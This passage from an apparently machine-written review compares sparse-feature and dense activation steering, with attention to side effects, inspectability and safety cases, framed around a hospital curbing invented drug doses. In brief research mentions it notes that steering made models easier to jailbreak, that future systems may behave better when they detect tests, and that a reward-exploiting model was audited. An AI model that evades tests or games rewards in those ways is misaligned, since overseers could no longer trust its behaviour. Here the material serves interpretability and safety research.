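To summarise side effects, Siu and colleagues took every dataset outside the target category and calculated the typical change in its score:

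E = √( (1/n) Σ (steered score − original score)² )

Here *n* is the number of those datasets. If three scores stay the same and a fourth changes by 20 points in either direction, E is 10. The team then divided each method's improvement on the target by E. For hallucination, the best ratio was 1.71, from one of the principal-component methods on Llama. On Gemma, four of the five methods had negative ratios. Since E can't be negative, these methods must have made hallucination worse on average. Siu and colleagues instead describe a negative ratio as a case where side effects grew more than the target behaviour improved.

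Steering the models to contradict supplied texts less often also shifted their political leanings, which nobody could have predicted from that goal. Gemma chose more left-leaning statements and Llama more right-leaning ones. Llama's shift may matter less in practice than it sounds, because about two thirds of its replies to the political questions were not valid answers and the team instead compared the probabilities it gave to the two options.

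The side effects depended on the steering method as well as the model. When the team steered Llama to give fewer false answers to the Wikipedia questions, one method also made it contradict supplied text less often, and another made it do so more often. A dense vector's side effects are therefore no easier to predict from its purpose than a feature's are from its label.

Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average, far less than in the studies of feature steering. But the comparison is unfair to feature steering, because Siu and colleagues first discarded any direction that noticeably changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions. Without that filter, side effects often more than doubled. A deployer could apply the same filter to SAE features. Another precaution was to steer only when the model's activation resembled its activations on prompts of the target kind. This generally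 reduced hallucination more, with only slightly larger side effects, but in one test it still left Llama far more biased.

The choice of tests can also make side effects look smaller than they are. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé call an intervention specific if it changes only the intended behaviour. They distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it keeps closely related behaviour that should not change. Robust specificity means it keeps this related behaviour even on unusual or adversarial inputs.

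Goyal and Daumé applied these tests to five steering methods, none based on SAEs, that were meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests. The steered models mostly kept their general abilities and still refused most plainly worded harmful requests. But ordinary tests would have missed that the models became consistently easier to manipulate with prompts designed to get round their safeguards. This happened even when the researchers had built the steering to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

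If a hospital steered a model to abstain when it doesn't know a dose, control specificity would mean the model still gives the doses it does know. Robust specificity would mean it still gives them when a clinician misspells the drug or writes in Spanish. The sparse edit that ruined the small Whisper model's Mandarin lacked robust specificity.

### Whether sparse steering has fewer side effects

*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) provides some of the best evidence for sparsity itself, because it compares two autoencoders that differ only in their training penalty. One penalty pushes most feature values to zero, as in an ordinary SAE, while the other shrinks values without making them sparse. For all three models and all target classes, steering through the sparse autoencoder reached the target about as well and caused less movement relative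 to the other classes. But the paper measured distances inside the model, which may not match changes in what the model writes. A non-sparse autoencoder also differs from a mean-difference vector, so the result doesn't settle whether a deployer should prefer sparse-feature or mean-difference steering.

*CorrSteer* (2025) compares methods by their side effect ratio, the share of changed answers that went from right to wrong. On MMLU, one version of its sparse method made 182 of Gemma 2 2B's right answers wrong and corrected 697 wrong ones, a ratio of 0.21. Fine-tuning reached similar accuracy but changed about three times as many answers, and its ratio was twice as high. A dense method based on contrasting examples also had a high ratio.

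This ratio is a poor measure of side effects because it depends on how much good a method does as well as how much harm. A weak method that repairs five answers and spoils five has a ratio of 0.5, so it looks much worse than the method with a ratio of 0.21, although it spoils far fewer answers. The ratio also covers only the benchmark used to calculate it, so it would not reflect a shift in political views or a loss of ability in Mandarin.

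Studies of refusal give mixed results. Sparse steering did better in the jailbreak tests by Assogba and colleagues. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found that a sparse edit on one model looked more efficient than a dense vector spread across all layers, but less efficient than a dense vector at the same layer.

The Whisper study by Aparin and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison of sparse and dense edits for reducing hallucination. On the small model, the sparse edit harmed performance slightly less than the dense edit in English but much more in Mandarin. However, the study compared each method at its best setting, where the sparse edit removed far more hallucinations. A dense edit strong enough to remove as many might also have severely harmed Mandarin performance, and a weaker sparse edit might have avoided that harm.

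None of these studies compares the side effects of sparse and dense steering at equal hallucination reduction. A team could do this by tuning both methods until each removed, say, a third of a model's wrong answers, then counting the right answers each method lost and running the three kinds of specificity test on both steered models. Until someone does, the claim that sparse steering has fewer side effects is a reasonable hypothesis with little support from tests of behaviour.

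### Predicting side effects from measurements

Even if labels are a poor guide to the side effects of steering with a feature, an examiner might be able to predict them from the feature's other properties. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan tested this on 300 features in each of four models. For each feature, Duan chose some Wikipedia passages that activate it strongly and others that activate it barely or not at all. Duan then added the feature's direction at the last token with a strength of 1, and recorded how the model's scores for every possible next token changed and how features in a later layer changed.

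The first measure of a clean edit is stability, which is high if the edit has the same effect on every passage. If Δᵢ is the list of score changes on passage *i* and Δ̄ is the average of these lists, then

stability = average over passages of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

A value of 1 means that the edit always moves the model's predictions along the same line, and a value near 0 means that its effect on one passage is a poor predictor of its effect on the next. For the other measure, collateral spread, Duan counted the features in the later layer that changed by more than 0.05, averaged this count over passages, and divided it by the average size of the score changes. Without the division, a feature could appear to have few side effects simply because it had almost no effect at all.

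Duan tried to predict both measures from properties that anyone can compute without steering:

- crowding, meaning how close a feature's direction is to its nearest neighbours in the dictionary, and other facts about its geometry
- how often and how strongly the feature is active
- which other features tend to be active at the same time
- the direct footprint, meaning how much the feature's direction would change the next-token scores if it skipped the remaining layers

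These properties, excluding activation strength, ranked features better than frequency alone on all four models. For the raw count of disturbed features, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings ranged from 0.38 on Gemma to 0.63 on Llama (1 is a perfect match).

Duan then used the predictions to choose features. The next table compares, on new passages, the features Duan predicted to be clean with those predicted to be messy. Differences marked "n.s." are small enough to be due to chance.

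| Model | Strongest single predictor | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral spread, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Crowding | 0.61 and 0.54 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | Direct footprint | 0.88 and 0.80 | 0.68 and 0.71 (n.s.) |
| Gemma 2 2B | Length of encoder direction | 0.17 and 0.21 (n.s.) | 0.43 and 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct footprint | 0.22 and 0.21 (n.s.) | 0.21 and 0.28 |

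The chosen features did better on both measures only on GPT-2. The strongest predictor also changed from model to model, probably because the dictionaries differ so much. The SAEs for GPT-2 and Pythia have crowded directions, so crowding is informative there. Gemma's directions are much less crowded, but many more of its features are active together. Llama's features vary most in their direct footprint. Duan offers these differences as context, since four models with different kinds of SAE are too few to test an explanation. Even replacing Llama's SAE with one four times as wide changed which measure the screening improved.

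The hospital therefore can't assume that a rule learned on one model applies to another. The examiner would first have to steer with a few hundred features of the hospital's own SAE to learn which properties matter there, before screening feature 4,112. This would still take less work than testing every candidate in full.

The forecast would also be fairly vague. It estimates how many other features an edit disturbs but doesn't identify which behaviours will change, so the examiner couldn't use it to decide whether to worry about arithmetic or Spanish. On Llama, even the "clean" features had quite different effects on different passages (stability was 0.22). The tests also used gentle steering. On GPT-2, the advantage in collateral spread faded when Duan doubled the strength from 1 to 2, and real edits to reduce hallucination can be far stronger.

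In a later study, *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how strongly a deployer must push a feature to get a given effect, but they didn't measure side effects. They defined the required strength as the smallest tested strength that raises a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features in crowded parts of the dictionary usually needed less strength (rank correlation of up to −0.55), probably because pushing a crowded feature also pushes its neighbours, some of which also increase refusal. The method ranks features by the strength they need but can't predict the strength itself, and on Qwen3 8B it failed to rank the features that did respond.

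Khan and colleagues leave side effects to future work. Crowding was also the best predictor of collateral spread on GPT-2, so the features that are easiest to steer may disturb the most neighbours. But they also need less steering strength, which might more than offset that disturbance. An examiner shouldn't treat a low required strength as a sign of safety until someone has measured required strength and side effects on the same features.

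### Forecasting the side effects of dense vectors

None of the predictors in these studies uses a feature's label, and a deployer can take similar measurements of a dense vector. Ong, Sim and colleagues did this for mean-difference vectors in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen 2.5 7B in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026). They listed 67 behaviours, such as concision, thoroughness and admitting uncertainty, and computed a vector for each. About 50 vectors per model reliably changed their target behaviour. They steered with each of these at five strengths on 96 prompts, and another language model rated every reply on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4.

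Each vector had significant side effects on an average of between 22 and 33 other behaviours, typically changing their ratings by 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random vectors changed the ratings by only about 0.007. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation, with many vectors making replies either longer and more explanatory or shorter and blunter. An examiner who knew only this pattern could foresee a good part of what a new vector would do.

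Many side effects were asymmetric. On the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. A hospital that wants its model to admit doubt about drug doses would want to know in advance that steering could make it less thorough. The cosine between the two vectors can't predict this asymmetry, because it is the same whichever vector the hospital adds. Across all the behaviours, the best of several similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Overlap between directions caused the side effect in the worked example with two features, but it is a poor predictor of side effects in real models.

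Ong and colleagues got better forecasts by estimating how a steering vector changes as it passes through the model. They used ordinary, unsteered text to learn how activations at the steering layer relate to activations four or five layers later. They also trained a linear probe at the later layer to recognise each behaviour. To forecast a side effect, they passed the steering vector through the learned relation and checked whether the probe's reading went up or down. The method correctly predicted the direction of 68% to 78% of the side effects it flagged as large. The size of an effect depended mainly on the affected behaviour, since some behaviours are easy to disturb with any vector.

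This forecast is more useful to an examiner than a count of disturbed features, because it describes behaviours people care about. The hospital could list the behaviours that matter to its clinicians, train a probe for each, and use the probes to check any proposed edit. The method needs only a vector and the probes, so it should also work for the decoder direction of feature 4,112, although the team tested only mean differences. The hospital would still need to run the steered model on real questions, because between a fifth and a third of the flagged effects went the opposite way from the forecast.

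## Whether dense steering can be made inspectable

Suppose the hospital replaces feature 4,112 with a mean-difference vector because the vector prevents more invented drug doses. According to the fourth premise in the case for sparse steering, the hospital's examiner can no longer find out what the edit changes. If that is wrong, the hospital can use the stronger method and still have the edit inspected. The most obvious way to inspect a dense vector fails badly, but other ways work at least in part, and several of them don't need an SAE.

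### Reading the vector with an SAE

The obvious way to make dense steering inspectable is to steer with the dense vector and use an SAE only to interpret it. The vector has the same dimension as an activation, so the examiner can pass it through the SAE's encoder and look up the labels of the active features. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) tried this in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* with a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. They computed the vector from 340 pairs of prompts for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and decomposed it with a Gemma Scope SAE.

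The reading was almost useless, because four of the steering vector's five most active features were also among the top five when they encoded a vector of zeros, which contains no information. The top feature, number 4888, had a value of 95 for the steering vector and 89 for the zeros.

This happens because the encoder was trained on ordinary activations, which share a large component regardless of the text. That component pushes the reading of feature 4888 far below zero, and the encoder has learned a bias of about 86 to cancel it. A mean-difference vector is one average minus another, so the subtraction removes the shared component. The encoder still adds the bias, so the feature looks highly active. Scaling the vector up to the length of an ordinary activation doesn't help, because scaling can't restore the missing component.

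The other problem is that feature values can't be negative, while a steering vector can lower a feature as well as raise it. Of the features that were active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative set. When the vector points away from such a feature, the SAE gives it a value of zero and can give a positive value to the wrong feature. For example, feature 14004 was strongly active on the negative prompts, so the vector pushes against it. Its cosine with feature 3517 is −0.82, so a push of −10 along feature 14004 is also a push of +8.2 along feature 3517. An examiner would see feature 3517, which was rarely active on either set of prompts, but not feature 14004.

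### Decompositions that allow for subtraction

Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding every example first and subtracting the feature values afterwards. Each activation equals the decoder's output plus the reconstruction error, so averaging over both sets and subtracting gives

v = Σᵢ (mean fᵢ on positives − mean fᵢ on negatives) dᵢ + (mean error on positives − mean error on negatives)

The equation is exact, and it allows negative weights. The hospital could steer with *v* at full strength and give the examiner the weights to explain it. The last term is the part of the vector that has no labels. It could be large because it combines the errors from two sets of examples. The list of features could also run to thousands. Mayne and colleagues left testing this idea to later work.

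In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) found much shorter lists for a model that describes images. They computed vectors that make the model describe a picture of one thing (the source) as a picture of another (the target), such as a farm scene as a pizza. They then searched for a few SAE directions whose weighted sum, with negative weights allowed, pointed the same way as each vector. Sums of about 20 features steered about as well as the original vectors. As an examiner would hope, the features with positive weights were active on images of the target, and those with negative weights were active on images of the source.

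Pizzas and farms are easy cases, though, because an SAE trained on captioned pictures is likely to have features for common objects. It may not have such a clear feature for the difference between knowing a dose and guessing it. A 20-feature copy that steers as well as the original may also have different side effects, because the original's side effects could come from the part the copy leaves out. If the copy works well enough, it would be safer for the hospital to deploy it than to deploy the original and show the examiner the copy's labels.

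Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, paired each activation from the positive examples with the most similar one from the negative examples, subtracted, and trained a new SAE with only 16 features on the differences. This avoids both of the earlier problems, because the SAE learns from differences and can give a decrease its own direction. A language model then labelled each direction by comparing answers with and without it, so the labels describe what steering does, unlike ordinary feature labels. Another language model scored the labels on new instructions.

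One vector, computed from medical research answers minus general ones, was split into directions for cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. Another, computed from unsafe answers minus safe ones, included directions that made the model call a request illegal. Removing such directions changed the vector's effect as expected in most settings. An examiner would want to know that a vector contains parts that work against its purpose.

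Hiramatsu and colleagues present their main results as an existence proof. Only two to seven of the 16 directions passed their filter for relevance, accuracy and overlap, so the named parts don't account for the whole vector. The filter also explains some of the improvement in consistency, since applying it to randomly chosen differences helped too. They sampled 8,192 examples for each side of the comparison, far more than the 400 cases in the triage experiment, so a hospital would need a large collection of known and invented doses to try the method.

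### Boosting the features that matter

Other methods use an SAE to build a better vector. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, SDCV, which has four steps.

1. Encode the activations of all the positive and negative examples.
2. Score each feature by the difference between its average values on the two sets, divided by the sum of its variances within them.
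3. Multiply the values of the *k* highest-scoring features by a number *m* between 10 and 100, decode, and add the reconstruction error back.
4. Compute the mean difference from these altered activations.

The abstract describes this as keeping the most discriminative features, but the method also keeps all the others, along with the error. Writing K for the chosen features, the new vector is

v′ = v + (m − 1) Σ_{i∈K} (mean fᵢ on positives − mean fᵢ on negatives) dᵢ

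SDCV adds a large labelled part to the ordinary mean-difference vector, so the unlabelled part becomes a smaller share of the total but never goes away. How much an examiner can read depends on *k*, the number of labelled features. The experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, whose SAE has 131,072 features, used values from 50 to 50,000, and nobody can check 50,000 labels.

Zhao and colleagues report that SDCV raised success rates by 4 to 16 percentage points on six tasks, including sycophancy and political speech, but their results for mean-difference vectors on Llama range from 2 to 16 points. Five of those six gains are 6 points or less, which is at most three of the 50 test prompts per task. Some of the smaller gains may also come from extra tuning, since SDCV's settings could be chosen from 35 combinations of *k* and *m*, and the plain vector has no such settings. None of the tasks measured hallucination.

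### Steering within a few features

*SAE-SSV* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2025) goes further and confines the vector to a small set of features. The method first selects the 128 features that best separate the two sets of examples. It then trains 50 linear classifiers on these features, averages their weights, and keeps only the features with the largest average weights. The starting vector is the difference between the two sets' average values on those features. An optimiser then adjusts it to move activations towards the target set and away from the other, with penalties for unnatural text and for using many features.

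One of their tasks was truthfulness. The table shows the share of answers that a language model judged to have the intended property.

| Model | Mean difference | Inference-time intervention | SAE-SSV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.7% | 31.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.6% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.8% | 21.4% | 27.2% |

He et al. steered all the models from factual towards hallucinated content, and in one example the steered model placed the Hubble Space Telescope underwater. The results therefore don't measure hallucination reduction. Reversing the vector might not produce it, because a model can state a falsehood about anything, but steering can't supply facts the model hasn't learned.

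The steering also made answers to new questions much worse. On TruthfulQA, Llama's false answers rose from 32.4% to 48.9%, and its incoherent or irrelevant answers rose from 9.8% to 41.3%. The increase in incoherent or irrelevant answers accounts for about two thirds of the drop in true answers.

The sparse features may not be the cause of the higher success rates. In a test on movie reviews with Llama, the unsteered model produced the target sentiment 12.3% of the time. The starting vector raised this to only 13.7%, while the optimised vector reached 63.2%. An ordinary mean-difference vector reached 45.6%. Almost all of the gain came from optimisation, which He and colleagues did not apply to a dense vector. Since any fixed sparse edit is also a dense vector, a dense version trained in the same way might do at least as well.

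### What survives of the audit

The appeal of a hybrid is that the hospital can show its examiner a list of labels. These are the six features with the largest weights in the truthfulness vector for Llama:

| Label, shortened | Weight |
|---|---|
| Punctuation marks | −0.40 |
| Misinformation, contradictions or inaccuracies | 0.39 |
| Opinions or expectations about the future | 0.38 |
| Dental health and maintaining a smile | −0.36 |
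| Personal experiences and emotions | 0.28 |
| Fruits and their characteristics | −0.28 |

It makes sense to raise a misinformation feature to produce falsehoods, but not to lower a dental health feature. The label may be wrong, or the feature's direction may have a useful effect unrelated to teeth. The true examples might also happen to mention teeth more often than the false ones, in which case the list of features has exposed a flaw in the data that a mean-difference vector alone would not show.

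An examiner can test a feature that looks irrelevant by deleting it from the steering vector and steering again. Mayne and colleagues mention earlier work in which removing such features sometimes improved the vector. If the effect persists, the hospital has a shorter list of features, but if it disappears, the labels don't explain why the vector works.

This is manageable for one odd feature but much harder for dozens. If 30 labels each had an independent 90% chance of being accurate, the chance that all were accurate would be about 4%. The optimiser also sets all the weights at once, so it may include one feature mainly to cancel an unwanted effect of another. Testing features one at a time would miss this. Of the five checks an examiner can make on a single feature, only the first, identifying what the hospital changed, stays easy. For the rest, the examiner mostly has to test the whole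 vector, as with any dense edit, and use the labels as hints about what to test.

### Checking the examples and the effects

A mean-difference vector is computed from a few hundred contrast examples, which an examiner can read in full, whereas nobody can read all the text used to train an SAE. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) reports that the two sets of contrast examples often differ in length, syntax, shared words, answer format or the framing of the task, so the examiner can look for these differences.

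The examiner can also measure how well the examples agree. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) builds on earlier evidence that a vector's reliability often depends more on its source data than on the model. It proposes that vectors are more reliable when the positive and negative activations are well separated. One of its measures compares the vector's direction with those of the individual examples. If most examples point in other directions, the vector is a poor summary of them, even if their text looks clean.

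A more revealing test keeps the vector fixed and changes the question. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from multiple-choice questions about social behaviour, in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". The vectors were meant to move a model's judgement towards the more acceptable answer. Gao and colleagues then reassigned the letters without recomputing the vectors. A vector that encodes "expected" should now push the model towards the new letter for "expected", while one that encodes the letter C should still push it towards C.

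The vectors mostly followed the letters rather than their meanings. With the original lettering, they shifted the models' preferences by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale, which would have looked like a success if no other lettering had been tested. When A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", they still shifted preferences by 3.00 towards the old letters, and by 0.33 away from the intended meanings. The letters had the larger effect in all five rearrangements.

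On a third dataset, about everyday actions, the dense vectors instead mostly followed the meanings. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, they followed the letters on average, but not in Qwen. Randomising the letters across examples is an easy precaution that makes their contribution average out, and the SAE study did this for its corrigibility vector.

Gao and colleagues also divided their vectors into parts without an SAE. They calculated which directions most affect the model's choice between letters, then split each vector into a component along those directions and a remainder. On average, the component had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of its effect on that choice. An examiner can therefore test a dense vector for a specific fault and find where in the vector it lies, but only if they already suspect that fault. Someone reading a list of features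 may notice faults that nobody had thought of.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traces what happens inside the model after the edit. In its experiments on refusal, vectors from different methods worked through similar pathways, and about 10% of the connections between components were enough to reproduce the effect. It also describes a way to break down a vector's interaction with attention, the part of the model that moves information between tokens. The method works for any vector, including the direction of an SAE feature, so this kind of explanation isn't unique to sparse steering. However, refusal is a particularly simple behaviour to steer, and knowing the pathway wouldn't let a hospital predict which of its answers will change.

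To inspect dense steering, the examiner has to run the steered model on a broad set of questions. Gao and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores and free-form answers can lead to different conclusions, so the questions should take the form clinicians use.

### Monitoring a trait direction

A dense direction can also measure the trait it steers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, a 2025 method that starts from a written description of a trait such as sycophancy. An automated procedure generates replies with and without the trait, and the persona vector is the difference between their mean activations. Subtracting this vector suppresses the trait, and measuring how far new activations extend along it shows whether the trait is present.

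*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) gives the measurement as a dot product. For an average activation *a* over a reply and a persona vector *x*,

s = a · x

A higher score means that the activation points more strongly towards the trait. The study compares these scores with the model's choices, such as how many dollars it shares with another player, and with a language model's ratings of its replies. The comparison matters because only behaviour can show that the direction corresponds to the trait it is named after.

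A hospital could compute a persona vector *x* for hallucination and monitor the model's score on it, meaning the dot product of *x* with the model's activation. If the hospital also steers with *x*, a lower score doesn't by itself show that the model invents fewer doses, because subtracting α*x* from an activation automatically lowers its score by α‖x‖². The hospital could avoid this problem by running the finished replies through the unsteered model and measuring the score there.

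Such readings can correct a deployer's expectations. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants predicted how strongly their instructions to a chatbot would activate various traits. Their predictions correlated with the persona-vector readings for all 15 analysable traits, but differed significantly for 11. Participants generally expected more of the good traits and less of the bad ones than the readings showed. However, the study uses the readings as ground truth, so it can't show whether the predictions or the readings were closer to the chatbot's actual behaviour.

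### Describing activations in words

Recent methods try to describe activations in plain language, without using features or gauges. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. An examiner could ask whether the activations indicate uncertainty about a dose, without first finding a feature for that uncertainty.

An oracle's answers can look more reliable than they are. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. If the text contains a rare drug name, the oracle could guess that the model is unsure without detecting any uncertainty. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a question could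 change their own oracles' scores by 10%. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, prefer a method that doesn't need questions. One language model writes a description of an activation, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activation. The trained systems explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations of three Claude models.

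This method can inspect dense steering. The team steered Claude Opus 4.6 with mean-difference vectors for the belief that it was being tested. On all six evaluations, steering towards this belief made the descriptions mention testing more often, and steering away made them mention it less. This happened even on evaluations where the model's replies never mentioned a test. A hospital could likewise compare descriptions of steered and unsteered activations to look for unintended changes. Describing the steering vector on its own would be riskier, because the system learned from whole activations and its description of a difference between them may be misleading, as the SAE's output was.

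The process also runs in reverse, turning descriptions into activations. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description that said the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit", rebuilt activations from both versions, and used the difference as a steering vector. Steering changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model obey the user more often. A dense vector built this way comes with a readable account of its purpose, although the account may not cover everything the vector does.

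The descriptions did better than SAE features when an AI agent audited the reward-exploiting model from Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise. With the descriptions, the agent could identify the cause without seeing any training data. An SAE did not reliably help, with or without that data.

The descriptions make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which is a problem in a tool for checking a hallucination fix, and more training didn't reduce that rate. For a passage on Korean history, one description cited a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true. But a drug dose is the sort of detail that the descriptions get wrong. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a sentence in a description, whereas anyone can recompute an SAE feature from its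 fixed formula.

Compute also limits the method. For Gemma 3 27B, the main training stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and each description takes about 500 tokens to write. A hospital could describe a sample of activations before approving an edit, but describing them for every token of every later reply would be impractical. For continuous monitoring, the hospital would need a method that uses less compute, such as a linear probe or a persona vector.

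## What a safety case needs, and how much accuracy inspection is worth

If the first four premises hold for the hospital, clamping feature 4,112 leaves more invented drug doses than a dense vector would, but the examiner can learn more about what the clamp changes. The fifth premise is that this knowledge is worth the extra errors. Whether it is depends on what the examiner can do with it. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, such knowledge goes into a safety case.

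### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts. The scope describes the system and its conditions of use. The objectives define "safe enough", for example as a maximum rate for a given type of accident. The evidence consists of observable facts, such as test results. The arguments break each objective into smaller claims and explain why the evidence supports them. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the arguments convince them otherwise.

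Safety objectives have to be about outcomes, so "an examiner can inspect the edit" does not qualify. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) describes a template for arguing that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and its first step is to ask why the project needs interpretability. To count auditability in favour of feature 4,112, the hospital has to name a harm that auditability makes less likely.

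One possible benefit of inspection is finding harms that tests miss. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses arguments that a system is safe because it behaves well across a wide range of tests. Such arguments can fail if deployment differs from the tests, or if a rare input causes serious misbehaviour. Suppose a misspelt drug name combined with a child's weight makes the model recommend a tenfold overdose, and this combination occurs once in 20,000 questions. A test of 1,000 questions has only about a 5% chance of including it, while 100,000 real questions would include it about five times. An examiner could in principle discover this failure by inspecting the model's internals, even if no test question triggered it.

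Another reason to look inside a model, according to Buhl and colleagues, is that future systems may detect tests and behave better during them. This concern is serious for deceptive models but has little bearing on invented doses, since hallucination usually doesn't involve deception.

Safety engineers have criticised how AI researchers use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point to a published example that gives evidence for the claim "this AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack" but doesn't argue why that evidence is enough. The hospital would make the same mistake if it wrote "the edit has no harmful side effects" and attached the label of feature 4,112 as evidence. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision already made. To avoid this, the hospital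 should list the hazards before it chooses a steering method, and keep updating the list after launch.

### A safety case for the hospital's model

The hospital's safety case might cover English questions from clinicians about adult doses of drugs that the hospital stocks. It would specify the model and the exact edit, and would lapse if either changed. The main objective might be to keep dangerous doses to fewer than one answer in 1,000. The table lists the claims the hospital would have to support.

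| Claim | Main evidence | What a named feature adds |
|---|---|---|
| The steered model gives few dangerous doses | Error rates on new questions | Nothing |
| It still gives the doses it knows | Right answers lost and abstentions added | Nothing |
| Steering does no harm on other tasks | Tests of arithmetic, diagnosis, misspelt questions and so on | Ideas about what to test |
| The benefit extends to questions unlike the tests | Trials on other wards, monitoring after launch | A reason to expect it, if the label is right |
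| Staff catch most of the remaining errors | A trial with clinicians and pharmacists | Little |
| The running system is the one the hospital tested | Software records | Nothing that a stored dense vector lacks |

A safety case depends mainly on measured error rates. If the true rate of dangerous doses were one in 1,000, the model would answer 3,000 test questions without giving a dangerous dose only about 5% of the time. Getting no dangerous doses in 3,000 answers is therefore reasonable evidence that the model meets the main objective, if the test questions resemble real ones. The calculation is the same whether the hospital uses a feature, a dense vector or a better prompt.

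The named feature is most useful for questions unlike those in the tests. If feature 4,112 represents doubt about facts in general, clamping it might also prevent the model from inventing doses of a drug approved last month, which no test question mentions. If it represents only the word "may", there is no reason to expect this. To use the feature as evidence, the hospital has to show that the label fits the texts that activate it, that the label still holds at the clamped value, and that the clamp reduces errors because it changes the model's representation of doubt. If the hospital can't show all three, it has to rely on tests and monitoring alone, as it would with a dense vector.

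*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) considers a model that advises when to take patients off a ventilator. It places explanations at particular points in a safety argument and similarly concludes that they are valuable but can't assure safety by themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, likewise treats interpretability as one method among many, and lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one of its risks.

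### The dispute over opaque but accurate tools

People in medicine were having a version of this argument before anyone steered a language model. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for models that people can understand directly, such as short lists of rules. An explanation of an opaque model is a second model that imitates the first. It must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful variables.

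Rudin's argument gives sparse steering less support than it may seem to. An SAE is a second model that approximates the first model's activations with measurable error, and a feature label briefly describes one part of that approximation. Steerling-8B is closer to what Rudin recommends, because its named concepts are part of the model, but in the triage experiment editing relevant concepts worked no better than editing random ones. For drug doses, the hospital could follow Rudin's advice more directly by using a table of approved doses, which is an interpretable model, and limiting the language model to working out which row the clinician needs.

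The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite side in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and many treatments that made sense in theory turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that medicine should judge tools by their validated accuracy in a specific use, and that insisting on explanations could harm patients if it makes the tools less accurate.

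On this view, the hospital should choose the dense vector if a good trial shows that it leaves fewer dangerous answers, and should use it only for the kinds of questions in the trial. But a trial of a steering edit covers a smaller share of the situations in which it will be used than a trial of aspirin does, because clinicians can type anything into a language model, while aspirin tablets are all much the same. The evidence for dense steering, including the triage experiment, is also far below London's standard.

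Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that explanations can make things worse. A heat map may show that a model used the right part of an X-ray without showing what it detected there, and a doctor may assume that it detected what the doctor would have. They recommend thorough validation, both in the hospital that developed the tool and elsewhere, and advise against requiring explainability.

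Their main target is explanations of decisions about individual patients. If the hospital displayed "uncertainty about facts: raised" beside each answer, clinicians might well trust the answer more for no good reason. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) similarly questions whether clinicians have the technical expertise to interrogate a model's explanations. An examiner who spends weeks testing one feature is less likely to be misled.

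None of these positions gives the hospital a reason to accept more invented doses in return for a feature label. Rudin would not consider either steered model interpretable, and the others would choose between them by measured performance. The best remaining argument for the sparse method is that inspection can prevent rare and serious failures that validation misses.

### What the law requires

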